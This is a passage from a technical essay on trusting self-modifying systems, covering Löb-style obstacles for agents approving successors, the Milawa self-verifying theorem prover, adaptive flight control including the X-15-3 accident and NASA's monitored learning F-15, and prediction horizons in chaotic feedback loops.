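The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker logic. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ together with the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. A controller that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, because T₁₀₀ contains the step that was missing. However, every successor can prove less than its predecessor. With one replacement a day, the controller reaches T₀ after 100 days and can no longer approve a successor of the same kind. As part of this research, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar developed reflection for HOL, a logic used by several theorem provers, in a paper covered by Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

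One could instead look for a consistent logic that lets a system trust its own proofs to some extent. But too much trust is also dangerous, as Fallenstein and Soares (2014) showed with their "procrastination paradox" in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. For example, suppose a heating controller must flush the pipes once, on any day, and may skip a day if it can prove that a later version will do it. Monday's controller can prove that Tuesday's will either flush the pipes or prove that a later one will. If it trusts Tuesday's proof, it can conclude that the pipes get flushed in both cases, so it skips Monday. Every later controller does the same, so the pipes are never flushed. A deadline would help in this example, because the last day's controller has no later one to rely on.

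Another way to avoid the obstacle is to have agents reason probabilistically, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 (recounted by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport in *Understanding Trust*, 2025). Such an agent only needs to consider its successor's conclusions probably right. *Logical Induction* (2016), a MIRI paper, presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement of a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves these probabilities over time. Its central requirement is, very roughly, that if the probabilities were market prices, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and limited possible losses could make unlimited profits.

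A related paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), describes how far such an algorithm relies on its own future probabilities. If today's calculation assumes that the algorithm will later give a statement a probability above 70%, then under that assumption the algorithm already gives the statement a probability of at least about 70%. The 70% cutoff has to be slightly blurred, so that a future probability very close to it counts only in part. Otherwise a sentence such as "tomorrow the algorithm will give this sentence a probability below 50%" would be a counterexample. If tomorrow's probability is below 50%, the sentence is certainly true, so it would be a mistake to accept that figure.

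This kind of trust is too weak for a certificate because it holds in the limit, as the algorithm runs for longer and longer, and gives no bound on the error on a particular day. A controller could make all its important changes before the probabilities became reliable. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility approve successors like themselves, a positive result that Armstrong's observation did not provide. They work with several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made any observations.

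Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* accepts that there are open philosophical questions here but doubts that they are important for safety.

A less demanding solution for a gate is to change what the controller must prove. Suppose the controller follows two rules. It may operate the heater only with a proof in T that this is safe, and it may replace itself only with a proof in T that the replacement follows both rules. It can approve an exact copy, because it can prove from the copy's code that the copy follows the rules. The controller never has to infer "this is safe" from "T proves that this is safe". Its designers make that inference once, when they decide to trust T, and by induction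 their trust covers every later version.

This solution has limits too. No version may act on a stronger logic than T, even when that would be useful. It must also be possible to prove each action safe when the controller takes it, for instance by proving that the backup could still keep the room in range afterwards. The solution also depends on how the rules are worded. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* examines an agent with a single, looser rule, under which it is enough to prove that an action is provably safe, or provably provably safe, and so on to any depth. That agent fails to trust its own copy because it cannot tell which depth the copy used. The two rules also don't help a Gödel machine, since a target theorem is about how useful a rewrite will actually be.

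### Milawa

Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, built a working system on a similar plan. The prover, Milawa, helps people find mathematical proofs and checks them. It begins with a simple proof checker and replaces it ten times, each time with a more powerful one. The current checker has to verify a proof about each new checker before Milawa installs it.

Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe the finished system. Its core, the kernel, is 1,700 lines of code in Lisp, a programming language. About 800 of them are the original checker, which accepts only proofs written out in full in the primitive rules of the logic. One of the kernel's commands, "switch", replaces the checker. Before it takes effect, the user must have proved a statement called the fidelity claim:

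For every proof the new checker accepts, the original checker accepts some proof of the same conclusion.

A small example shows how to prove this. Milawa's logic has no primitive rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A". The original checker therefore needs three lines: the given statement "A or B", the logical truth "not-A or A", and "B or A", which follows from these two by a primitive rule. Davis wrote a function that produces these three lines for any A and B, and proved that the original checker always accepts them. The second checker can then accept the swap as a single step. It never has to write out the longer proof because, as Moore explains in *Milawa*, proving that one exists is enough.

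Davis first tried to verify the prover's methods directly with the original checker, but proofs in its rules were too large to be practical. Milawa therefore works in stages, and each new checker adds only methods that the previous one can verify with proofs of a practical size. As an example, Davis and Myreen tried to build one proof, about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions, for every level, and measured its size in the memory cells from which Lisp builds lists.

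| Level | What the checker newly accepts as a single step | Size of the example proof (million cells) | Time to check it (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules of the logic | Could not be built | – |
| 2 | Basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Rules about equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling goals | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Steps that use recorded assumptions | 1,049 | 3,120 |
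| 6 | Core method for splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Full case splitting, with simplification | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Rewriting of expressions, with each major step recorded | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Rewriting without the record | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Rewriting with rules that have conditions | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining proof-finding methods | 27 | 163 |

At level 1, the attempt failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Checking took almost nine hours at level 2 and under three minutes at level 11. The gains vary from proof to proof, and in this example two levels were slightly slower than the ones before them. The fidelity claim for level 2 alone needed 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes of proofs, out of 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes for the whole sequence.

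Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle because its fidelity claim is about provability, not truth. The claim is that if the new checker accepts φ, then the original checker can prove φ. Löb's theorem would apply if the claim were that φ is true whenever the new checker accepts it. Every fidelity claim refers back to the original checker, so the eleventh checker can prove only what the first could have proved with enough time and memory. Milawa becomes much faster, but its logic never gets stronger. Its kernel would even install a checker that rejects every proof, which Davis and Myreen call "perfectly safe, though not useful". A Gödel machine has to prove more, because it makes a change only if it can show that the change will do some good.

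The fidelity claims are useless if the original logic is unsound, and Milawa cannot prove its own logic sound. Davis and Myreen proved it sound using HOL4, a separate theorem prover with a more expressive logic. This is the same solution as giving a successor a weaker logic, but they needed it only once because all eleven checkers share one logic.

They also proved that the kernel's code follows the logic. This matters for the switch command because the fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the kernel then runs a Lisp program. The kernel therefore creates the function and the program together from one definition, and doesn't let users redefine its own functions. Some mathematical functions can't be computed, such as one that picks out a proof of any provable statement. For these, the kernel creates a program that stops with an error message.

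The Lisp program in turn has to run correctly on the processor. Existing Lisp systems are far larger than Milawa's kernel, so Myreen and Davis wrote a smaller one called Jitawa, using methods from Myreen's earlier work on machine code. Jitawa translates each new checker into machine code while Milawa is running, so the system modifies itself at this level too. Jitawa consists of about 8,200 machine instructions, which they verified in HOL4, and a few hundred lines of unverified C and assembly code. Milawa's full sequence of replacements takes five days on Jitawa, about eight times as long as on a leading Lisp system.

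Davis and Myreen combined these results in one theorem. When Milawa runs on Jitawa, it either stops with an error message or reports only statements that are true in its logic, whatever input it receives and however anyone uses the switch command. A version of Jitawa that always stopped immediately would also satisfy the theorem, so they ran the whole sequence of replacements to show that Jitawa can complete it.

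The protected part of this design consists of the logic, the code that processes commands, and Jitawa. The software that finds the proofs does not need to be reliable. Davis's interface for Milawa lets users skip steps and add any axiom, which does no harm because the kernel checks the finished proofs from the beginning.

The guarantee could still fail if HOL4 has a bug, the mathematical model of the processor is wrong, the operating system fails to protect Milawa's memory from other programs, or a definition in the theorem means something other than intended. The programming and proofs took about four person-years.

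The verification uncovered two small mistakes in the kernel, neither of which would have let Milawa prove a false statement. One was an omission in the initial table that lists how many inputs each function takes. The other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed lists of inputs, which could probably have caused unpredictable behaviour on an ordinary Lisp system. Davis had written the kernel to be obviously correct, and many careful people had read it. Both mistakes also appear in the printed text of the dissertation.

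## Aircraft controllers that retune themselves in flight

An aircraft controller has to keep working when something goes wrong, whereas Milawa can stop with an error message. The controller's designers also know the air and the airframe only approximately. Engineers have nevertheless flown controllers that change their own settings since the 1950s. In these systems a fixed rule adjusts a few numbers, which is the mildest kind of self-modification, but one such controller contributed to the death of a test pilot, Major Michael Adams, on 15 November 1967.

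### The X-15-3 and its adjustable gain

Adams was flying the X-15-3, one of three X-15 rocket planes that NASA and the US Air Force used to study flight at extreme speeds and altitudes. A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for the tail surfaces to push against. In denser air, the same tail movement turned the aircraft sharply.

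This made it hard to choose the controller's gain, the number that sets how far the tail moves to correct a given error in the aircraft's rotation. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly. If it is too high, the corrections are too large given their delay, so each one causes a bigger error in the opposite direction. This begins at the critical gain, which falls as the tail becomes more effective.

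The X-15-3 had a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, that set its gains automatically. On the other two X-15s, the pilot selected them. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the method. The MH-96 compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the rate an ideal aircraft would reach after the same stick movement, and multiplied the difference by the gain. It raised the gain until the tail trembled slightly, a sign that the critical gain was near, and then adjusted the gain to keep the trembling below a preset size. The controller needed no measurements of speed or air pressure. The X-15-3 handled as before even when engineers fitted a distorted tail surface from another aircraft, or coated one side of the tail with half an inch of experimental material. NASA considered the MH-96 better than fixed gains for flights out of the atmosphere.

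However, the MH-96 could not always distinguish the trembling from other signals. Turbulence, stick movements and electrical noise could all lower the gain when nothing was unstable. On one flight, noise degraded the controller so badly that the pilot switched to manual control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air. The opposite error was more dangerous. A large command could saturate the electronics and hide the trembling, and the gain then rose past its critical value. The tail surfaces could move at only 26 degrees per second, so when the controller commanded faster movement, they fell behind and the oscillation sustained itself. The same two surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could leave no control in roll, as happened briefly on two flights.

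The controller's gain had an upper limit, but the limit did not make the aircraft safe. The gain rose to its maximum in near-vacuum, where it did no harm, but that same value was above the critical level once the aircraft returned to denser air. Limits on a self-adjusting parameter guarantee safety only if every value within them is safe in every condition the system will meet.

### The accident and the dispute about its cause

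*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight second by second. The B-52 released Adams at 10:30:07. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment on the right wingtip began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The programme's managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment. Warning lights for the computer and the instruments came on, and Adams reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft.

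Near the top of the climb, at about 261,000 feet, the nose was drifting to the right. Adams changed to manual control of the small rockets but did not correct the drift. He seems to have misread his main attitude display as if it were in its usual mode, and to have forgotten to switch off the MH-96. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, at 10:34:37, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the tail surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later.

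NASA reviewed the accident again in 2014. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Barshi and colleagues, who also worked on the review, conclude that the arcing started the accident and that ground controllers could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when they saw signs of trouble. But they also conclude that loads from the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain, and they think switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

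In their 2008 paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky had put more of the blame on the controller. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, went into a spin and showed a limit cycle. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft completed its flight despite the same fault. They concluded that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

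The simulation does not support so broad a claim. The simulated fault lasts for the rest of the flight, but the real electrical disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. Adams's aircraft also came out of its spin, which the simulated one never did. The result is good evidence that the MH-96 could not cope with a nearly useless tail surface, but not that the X-15-3 had one. In a later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek and colleagues ask more cautiously how the controller might have led to the crash. Neither side disputes that the oscillation ended Adams's chance of pulling out of the dive.

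### A proof that an adaptive controller is stable

Dydek and colleagues also point out that the MH-96 had no mathematical proof of stability. Such proofs usually follow a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. An engineer looks for a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that is large whenever the system is far from where it should be, and shows that this quantity never increases. The system can then never get further away than the function's starting value allows.

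A controller with one variable is enough to show how this works. Let x be the error in an aircraft's roll rate, in degrees per second, and let u be the controller's correction:

dx/dt = ax + u

The number a is constant but unknown. If it is positive, errors grow by themselves. The controller applies the correction u = −kx, where k is its gain, and adjusts the gain by the rule

dk/dt = γx²

so the gain grows as long as there is an error, at a speed set by the constant γ. As a Lyapunov function, take

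V = x² + (k − a)²/γ

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = 2x(a − k)x + 2(k − a)x² = 0

V therefore stays constant. Suppose the designers know only that a lies between −2 and 2. They set γ to 4, and the flight begins with k = 0 and an error of 1 degree per second. V starts at 1 + a²/4, which is at most 2. Since x² can never exceed V, the error never exceeds √2 (about 1.41) degrees per second. V also limits k to at most 4.83. Because the gain can't grow past that limit, the error must die away.

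This guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The equation is complete. The correction takes effect at once, the sensor has no delay, and the airframe doesn't bend.
- The number a stays the same throughout the flight.
- The designers know in which direction the control pushes.
- The control can push as hard and as fast as the rule demands.
- There are no gusts and no measurement noise.

Noise causes trouble because x² is never negative, so the rule can raise the gain but not lower it. If rapid measurement noise has a mean square of 0.01, the gain rises by about 0.04 per second even when the aircraft is flying perfectly. Under the equation, this rise is harmless because a higher gain only makes errors disappear faster.

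### Rohrs's counterexample

In real aircraft a high gain is not harmless. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what happens to adaptive controllers when the system contains fast movements that the designers' equation leaves out. Their best-known example has a simple model and a slightly more complicated reality. The model is

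dy/dt = −y + 2u

With the correction u = −ky, this becomes dy/dt = −(1 + 2k)y, which is stable for every positive gain. The real system also has a fast component between the command and its effect, like a tail surface that takes a fraction of a second to respond. Control engineers write the whole system as

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

where s stands for taking the rate of change. The first factor is the model and the second is the part it omits. With the same correction, the real system follows the equation

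y‴ + 31y″ + 259y′ + (229 + 458k)y = 0

where each dash stands for one more rate of change. By a standard test for equations of this form, it is stable for positive k only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458k. So the system becomes unstable when the gain passes about 17.

If the simple adaptive rule above controlled this system, with the same noise, the gain would pass 17 after about seven minutes. The proof would still be correct, but only for a system without the fast component. Rohrs and colleagues found the same weakness in the adaptive algorithms of their time, some of which had stability proofs. For example, certain oscillating commands could make the gain grow without limit until it excited the dynamics the model had left out.

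A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists modifications researchers developed to counter such instabilities. With a dead zone, the controller stops adapting when the error is small enough to be noise. Leakage pulls the gain back towards a normal value. Projection keeps the gain inside fixed limits. In the example, a cap of 10 would be enough, but to choose it an engineer has to know roughly where the real limit lies, and the model contains no information about that.

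Newer proofs still rely on assumptions, though weaker ones. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use projection to allow for unmodelled dynamics, but their result applies to linear systems that do not change over time and whose full state the controller can measure. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky prove that their controller keeps a changing aircraft within bounds if the commands vary slowly enough. Dydek and colleagues rely on this proof for the controller they call "provably correct", so that controller's guarantee would not cover abrupt manoeuvres, such as a pilot's attempts to recover from a spin.

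### NASA's learning F-15

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that learned during the flight and was meant to help a pilot land a damaged aircraft. The small network multiplied a few measurements by adjustable weights and added the results to the conventional controller's commands. It adjusted the weights eighty times a second to reduce the difference between the aircraft's response and the desired one. The design included a dead zone, leakage and limits on the weights.

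*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) mentions a Lyapunov proof that the errors and the weights stay bounded. But the project could not base its safety case on it. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) reports that attempts to prove stability in this way were "not conclusive". The network also ran on a single computer with no duplicate to catch its faults, while the conventional controller ran on four.

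The team therefore assumed that the network might at any moment send the worst possible command, a "hardover". This command rapidly drives a control surface in one direction and holds it there. If the aircraft could survive that, it did not matter what the network had learned. The pilots required that a disengagement change vertical acceleration by no more than 2 g and sideways acceleration by no more than 0.5 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The loads also had to stay below 80% of what the structure was designed to bear, which left a margin for errors in the load model.

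The first monitor switched the network off when the aircraft left a permitted range of speeds, angles and accelerations. In a simulated hardover, it switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft was already pitching up so fast that the acceleration peaked at about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the sideways acceleration became unacceptable without reaching the monitor's limit, so the network stayed on.

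The engineers then added a monitor that checked the network's commands instead of the aircraft's motion. It put a slowly moving window around each command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could follow. A command that kept going in one direction soon reached the edge, where the monitor slowed it down and stopped the network's learning. If the command stayed at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the monitor returned the aircraft to the conventional controller, fading the network out over one second.

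With this monitor, the acceleration in the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g instead of 10.5 g. In another simulation, of an already damaged aircraft, a hardover without the monitor put more than twice the design load on the forward fuselage. With the monitor, the load stayed well below the 80% limit.

The team tested each planned manoeuvre by simulating a hardover at each half-second in turn, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 simulations. If the load in any simulation exceeded 80% of the design load, the team flew the manoeuvre only if further simulations with recorded pilot inputs stayed within that limit. These tests sample many possible failures but are not a proof, since a hardover between two tested moments might be worse.

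In flight, the moving-window monitor switched the network off 14 times. Some of these shutoffs were probably unnecessary, because in simulation the monitor had sometimes switched the network off moments after it was engaged.

### What the network achieved

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes tests in which engineers deliberately made the F-15 less stable. Its two canards, small wings near the front, normally turned in response to the angle of the oncoming air. The engineers reversed this response, by a larger factor each time. The table gives how far the controller's gain could then fall, and how much extra lag the control loop could tolerate, before the aircraft became unstable.

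| Factor applied to the canards' response | Tolerable fall in gain, without learning | Tolerable fall in gain, with learning | Tolerable lag, without learning | Tolerable lag, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |

The network helped most when the aircraft was least stable. The pilots measured stability by moving the stick back and forth faster and faster. When they repeated this at the factor of −1.50, the network's weights kept changing instead of settling, and one reached its limit. The gain rose further, which reduced the safety margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warns that this could eventually have made the structure vibrate. The network reduced errors but did not measure the remaining margin, so it would have responded only once oscillations began.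 This is the same mechanism as in Rohrs's example, though here the monitors and the limits on the weights guarded against it.

Results were less encouraging when the engineers simulated a jammed tail surface. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that learning generally improved the response in pitch but made the aircraft tend to oscillate in roll as the pilot and the controller reacted to each other. The pilots' ratings did not consistently improve.

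One reason was that the pilots were learning too. One pilot first rated the aircraft with the jammed surface and no network 6 for approaching another aircraft and 5 for holding formation, on a scale where lower is better. On a later date he rated it 3 for both. The pilots had learned to move the stick diagonally, which compensated for the failure and left the network less to improve. These diagonal movements may also have affected what the network learned, because they linked pitch and roll movements that would otherwise be separate.

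### When to hand over control

The F-15's monitors are an example of the runtime assurance that Hobbs and colleagues describe. An influential early version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Designers verify a simple backup controller and find a set of states from which it can always keep the system safe. The complex controller controls the system only while its state is in that set. A Lyapunov function can define the set, and the proof is easier than for an adaptive controller because the backup does not change.

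The one-variable aircraft again gives a simple example. Suppose the roll-rate error x must stay between −10 and 10 degrees per second, a lies between −2 and 2, and the control can change the roll rate by at most 30 degrees per second every second. The backup uses the fixed correction u = −3x, which never demands more than 30 inside the permitted range. For the Lyapunov function V = x²,

dV/dt = 2(a − 3)x² ≤ −2x²

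so the error shrinks whenever the backup is in control. But the backup cannot take over instantly. Until it does, a faulty controller could push in the wrong direction with full force, and the error could grow by as much as 2 × 10 + 30 = 50 degrees per second every second. The monitor must therefore act while

delay × worst-case rate < remaining margin

Suppose the error must stay below 10 degrees and can grow by 50 degrees per second. If detecting the problem and handing over control take 0.02 seconds, the error can grow by 1 degree in that time, so the monitor must act before it reaches 9 degrees. If they take 0.1 seconds, the monitor must act before the error reaches 5 degrees. If they take 0.2 seconds, no threshold is low enough, because the error could grow by the full 10 degrees.

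In a real aircraft, the motion also continues after the backup has taken over. The F-15's first monitor acted at 6 g, but the load still peaked at 10.5 g, so it needed a margin of 4.5 g. The pilots' requirement allowed a peak of only 3 g from level flight at 1 g. If the overshoot were as large at lower thresholds, the monitor would have had to act at −1.5 g, so it would have switched the network off in level flight. The moving window solved this by limiting how fast a bad command could build up in the worst case, so the load changed less during the delay.

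The X-15-3 had automatic monitors for faulty electronics, but they did not stop the limit cycle. The remaining safeguard was for Adams to switch off the MH-96 himself. He had 17 seconds to do so, in an upside-down dive just after a spin, with instruments he had reason to distrust.

A reliable backup is especially hard to find for adaptive controllers, because their main purpose is to fly a damaged aircraft that a conventional controller handles badly. The damage on the test F-15 was simulated, but if a tail surface really jammed, returning to the conventional controller could make things worse. The monitor would then protect the aircraft from the network's mistakes but not from the damage.

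### Adaptive control on rockets and passenger aircraft

Adaptation can also be safe without a handover if the controller can adjust itself only a little. NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis missions to the Moon, has an adaptive controller that borrows ideas from the X-15's, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. It multiplies the output of a conventional controller by a single gain, which must stay within preset limits. Engineers can check that the rocket is stable throughout that range, a test that the MH-96's range of gains would have failed. They also have to consider how fast the gain can change, because a system that is stable at every fixed gain may become unstable if the gain varies quickly.

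NASA tested this controller on an F/A-18 fighter, where it suppressed an unstable interaction between the control system and vibrations of the airframe. The rocket's first flight, in November 2022, succeeded, but it was a weak test of the adaptive part, which the designers intended to change very little while the conventional controller was working well.

Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, tested a controller that learns in flight on a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet that two Dutch institutions use for research. The controller repeatedly estimated how the aircraft responded to its controls and recalculated its commands from the estimate, without a model prepared in advance. The team wrote 15 requirements for it and tested 11. The main reason for wanting such a controller is tolerance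 of failures, but tolerance of engine failures was among the four requirements left for later. The other three were resistance to turbulence, the quality of the response and how the aircraft handled for a pilot.

When Konatala and colleagues wrote, the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive flight controller for use in the national airspace. They list obstacles including unclear specifications, the difficulty of proving stability and a lack of effective monitoring tools. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had published guidance on machine learning, but it covered only systems that assist people or work alongside them, not more autonomous systems such as the one on the Citation.

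## How far ahead a feedback loop can be predicted

An adaptive flight controller and its aircraft form a feedback loop, because each correction changes the motion that the next correction responds to. A system that retrains on its own results is also a feedback loop. Small differences in such a loop can die away or grow, as in the oscillation that broke up the X-15-3. How far ahead anyone can predict a loop depends on how fast small errors grow, which the Lyapunov exponent measures.

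### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster knows a loop's rule exactly but knows its present state only to within a small error ε. After t steps, the error in the forecast is typically about

ε e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is negative, errors shrink. If it is positive, they grow exponentially, and mathematicians usually call the loop chaotic if it also stays within a bounded region. The forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance δ. *Learning to Predict Chaos* (2025) sets εe^(λT) equal to δ and solves for T, which gives the prediction horizon:

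T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

A standard example is the logistic map, which turns a number x between 0 and 1 into

4x(1 − x)

and then repeats this with the result. If x = sin²θ, the next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle and therefore any error in the angle, so λ = ln 2. With a tolerance of 0.1 and an initial error of one in a million, the horizon is about 17 steps. With an initial error of one in a trillion, it is about 37. Measuring the starting value a million times more accurately adds only 20 steps.

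If one run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.300001, they first differ by more than 0.1 at step 18, when their values are about 0.106 and 0.002. The formula describes typical growth and may not hold for a particular run. A single step can multiply a small error by almost 4, so an initial error of one in a million is certain to stay within the 0.1 tolerance for only the first 8 steps.

Yet x never leaves the interval from 0 to 1. On that interval x(1 − x) is between 0 and 1/4, so the next value, 4x(1 − x), is also between 0 and 1. This invariant holds at every step, including those too far ahead to forecast. It also holds if the system modifies itself by replacing the 4 with a new number r before every step, as long as r stays between 0 and 4, however the system chooses it. A gate therefore only has to check that r is in this range. If it lets through 4.1, a value of 0.5 leads to 1.025 and then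 to about −0.105, after which the values fall without limit.

A bound is useful only if it is as strict as the specification. If x had to stay below 0.9, the map with r = 4 would break that requirement about a fifth of the time for almost any starting value.

Some quantities in a system are also easier to predict than others. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) derives different limits for different parts of a learned model. Where errors grow exponentially, the horizon follows the logarithmic formula. Where they neither grow nor shrink, new errors add up steadily, and where they shrink, the total error stays bounded. If the system conserves a quantity exactly, there is no limit on how far ahead it can be predicted. Wang uses this to explain why astronomers can forecast eclipses millennia ahead but nobody can forecast the weather much beyond two weeks.

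A monitor can use the horizon to schedule its next measurement of the system. Wang tested this on a chaotic system with 40 variables, using the same forecaster and a fixed number of measurements throughout. When the timing came from a good estimate of the horizon, forecast error exceeded the tolerance 10% of the time in the median run. When the timing came from a model that overestimated error growth about threefold, the measurements ran out too early and this share rose to 63%.

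### Chaos in language models and in training

A language model normally chooses one token (a word or part of a word) and adds it to the text before choosing the next. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) instead kept the prompt fixed and fed back an average of all the token vectors, weighted by each token's probability. Depending on the settings, the loop either repeated a phrase such as "is it" or varied chaotically. In both cases, each state was a weighted average of the same fixed vectors, so it could not leave the region they span.

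Jones then ran each of 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice from the same starting point, changing only how the processor grouped the calculations, which changes the order of some additions and therefore the rounding. The text eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. The chaotic runs drifted 1% apart near the step that the horizon formula gives, with a median ratio of 0.91. For a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ and an exponent of 0.3, for example, the formula gives about 107 steps.

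Ordinary text generation behaves differently because tokens are discrete. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes how a tiny disturbance can stay hidden as long as both runs choose the same tokens. When one token differs, the runs separate abruptly. These jumps prevent a reliable estimate of the exponent. Ordinary generation also seems less sensitive to rounding. On 256 school mathematics problems, a change in grouping altered 2.3% of one model's answers when the model always chose the most likely token, and 21% when Jones used a published method that feeds back averages.

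Training is sensitive to small changes too, which matters for a system that produces its successor by training it. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of an image-recognition network, altered one slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. Altering a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a substantially different network. The same alterations had much less effect after 0.5% of the training. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, so the horizon formula doesn't apply directly to training.

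### Whether an agent can compute its own horizon

An agent that plans with forecasts needs to know how far ahead to trust them. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) defines an agent's horizon as the longest time for which its forecasts stay within the tolerance from every starting state. The paper's main proposition is that no consistent reasoning system can compute this horizon for every deterministic environment with a positive exponent.

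The argument starts from two standard results, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the horizon formula, and Ganguly claims nothing new about either. The proposition that combines them has only a proof sketch, which makes three appeals:

- To the halting problem, because the agent would have to compare its predictor with the environment at every future time.
- To the shadowing lemma, which states that in certain chaotic systems a calculation with rounding errors stays close to a true path from a slightly different start. Ganguly infers that the agent cannot verify the horizon it calculates.
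- To Gödel's second theorem, because a consistent system that cannot prove its own consistency may also be unable to prove that its forecasts stay accurate.

None of these is a proof. To use the halting problem, Ganguly would have to show how to turn any program into a chaotic environment whose horizon reveals whether the program stops. The positive exponent makes this harder because it implies that the error will eventually exceed the tolerance. An agent with an exact description of a bounded environment could simulate the environment and its own predictor side by side, with enough digits, until the error exceeds the tolerance. This method could fail only when the error exactly equals the tolerance.

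A similar conclusion is easy to prove if the environment need not be chaotic from the start, using a hidden program as in the thermostat example. Suppose the environment displays 0.3 until its hidden program stops, then switches to the logistic map. An agent that always forecasts 0.3 has an unlimited horizon exactly when the program never stops, so no algorithm can compute the horizon for every such environment. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out only a method that works in every case. An agent can still compute a horizon shorter than the true one, such as the 8 certain steps for the logistic map, which is enough to schedule a monitor's next measurement.

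### Retraining on data that the system influences

In many loops, the forecast changes what happens. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on recent loans, the new model learns partly from the effects of the old one.

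Perdomo and colleagues ask when repeated retraining settles down. In each round the bank uses its current model, collects the resulting data and fits the best model to them. Their theorem uses three numbers:

- The sensitivity s limits how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss, the penalty for errors, changes with the parameters or the data.
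- The convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards, which ensures a single clear minimum.

Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most sβ/γ. If s < γ/β, this factor is below 1, so repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting model, and further retraining leaves it unchanged. For each condition, the paper gives a counterexample showing that retraining may never settle if that condition fails.

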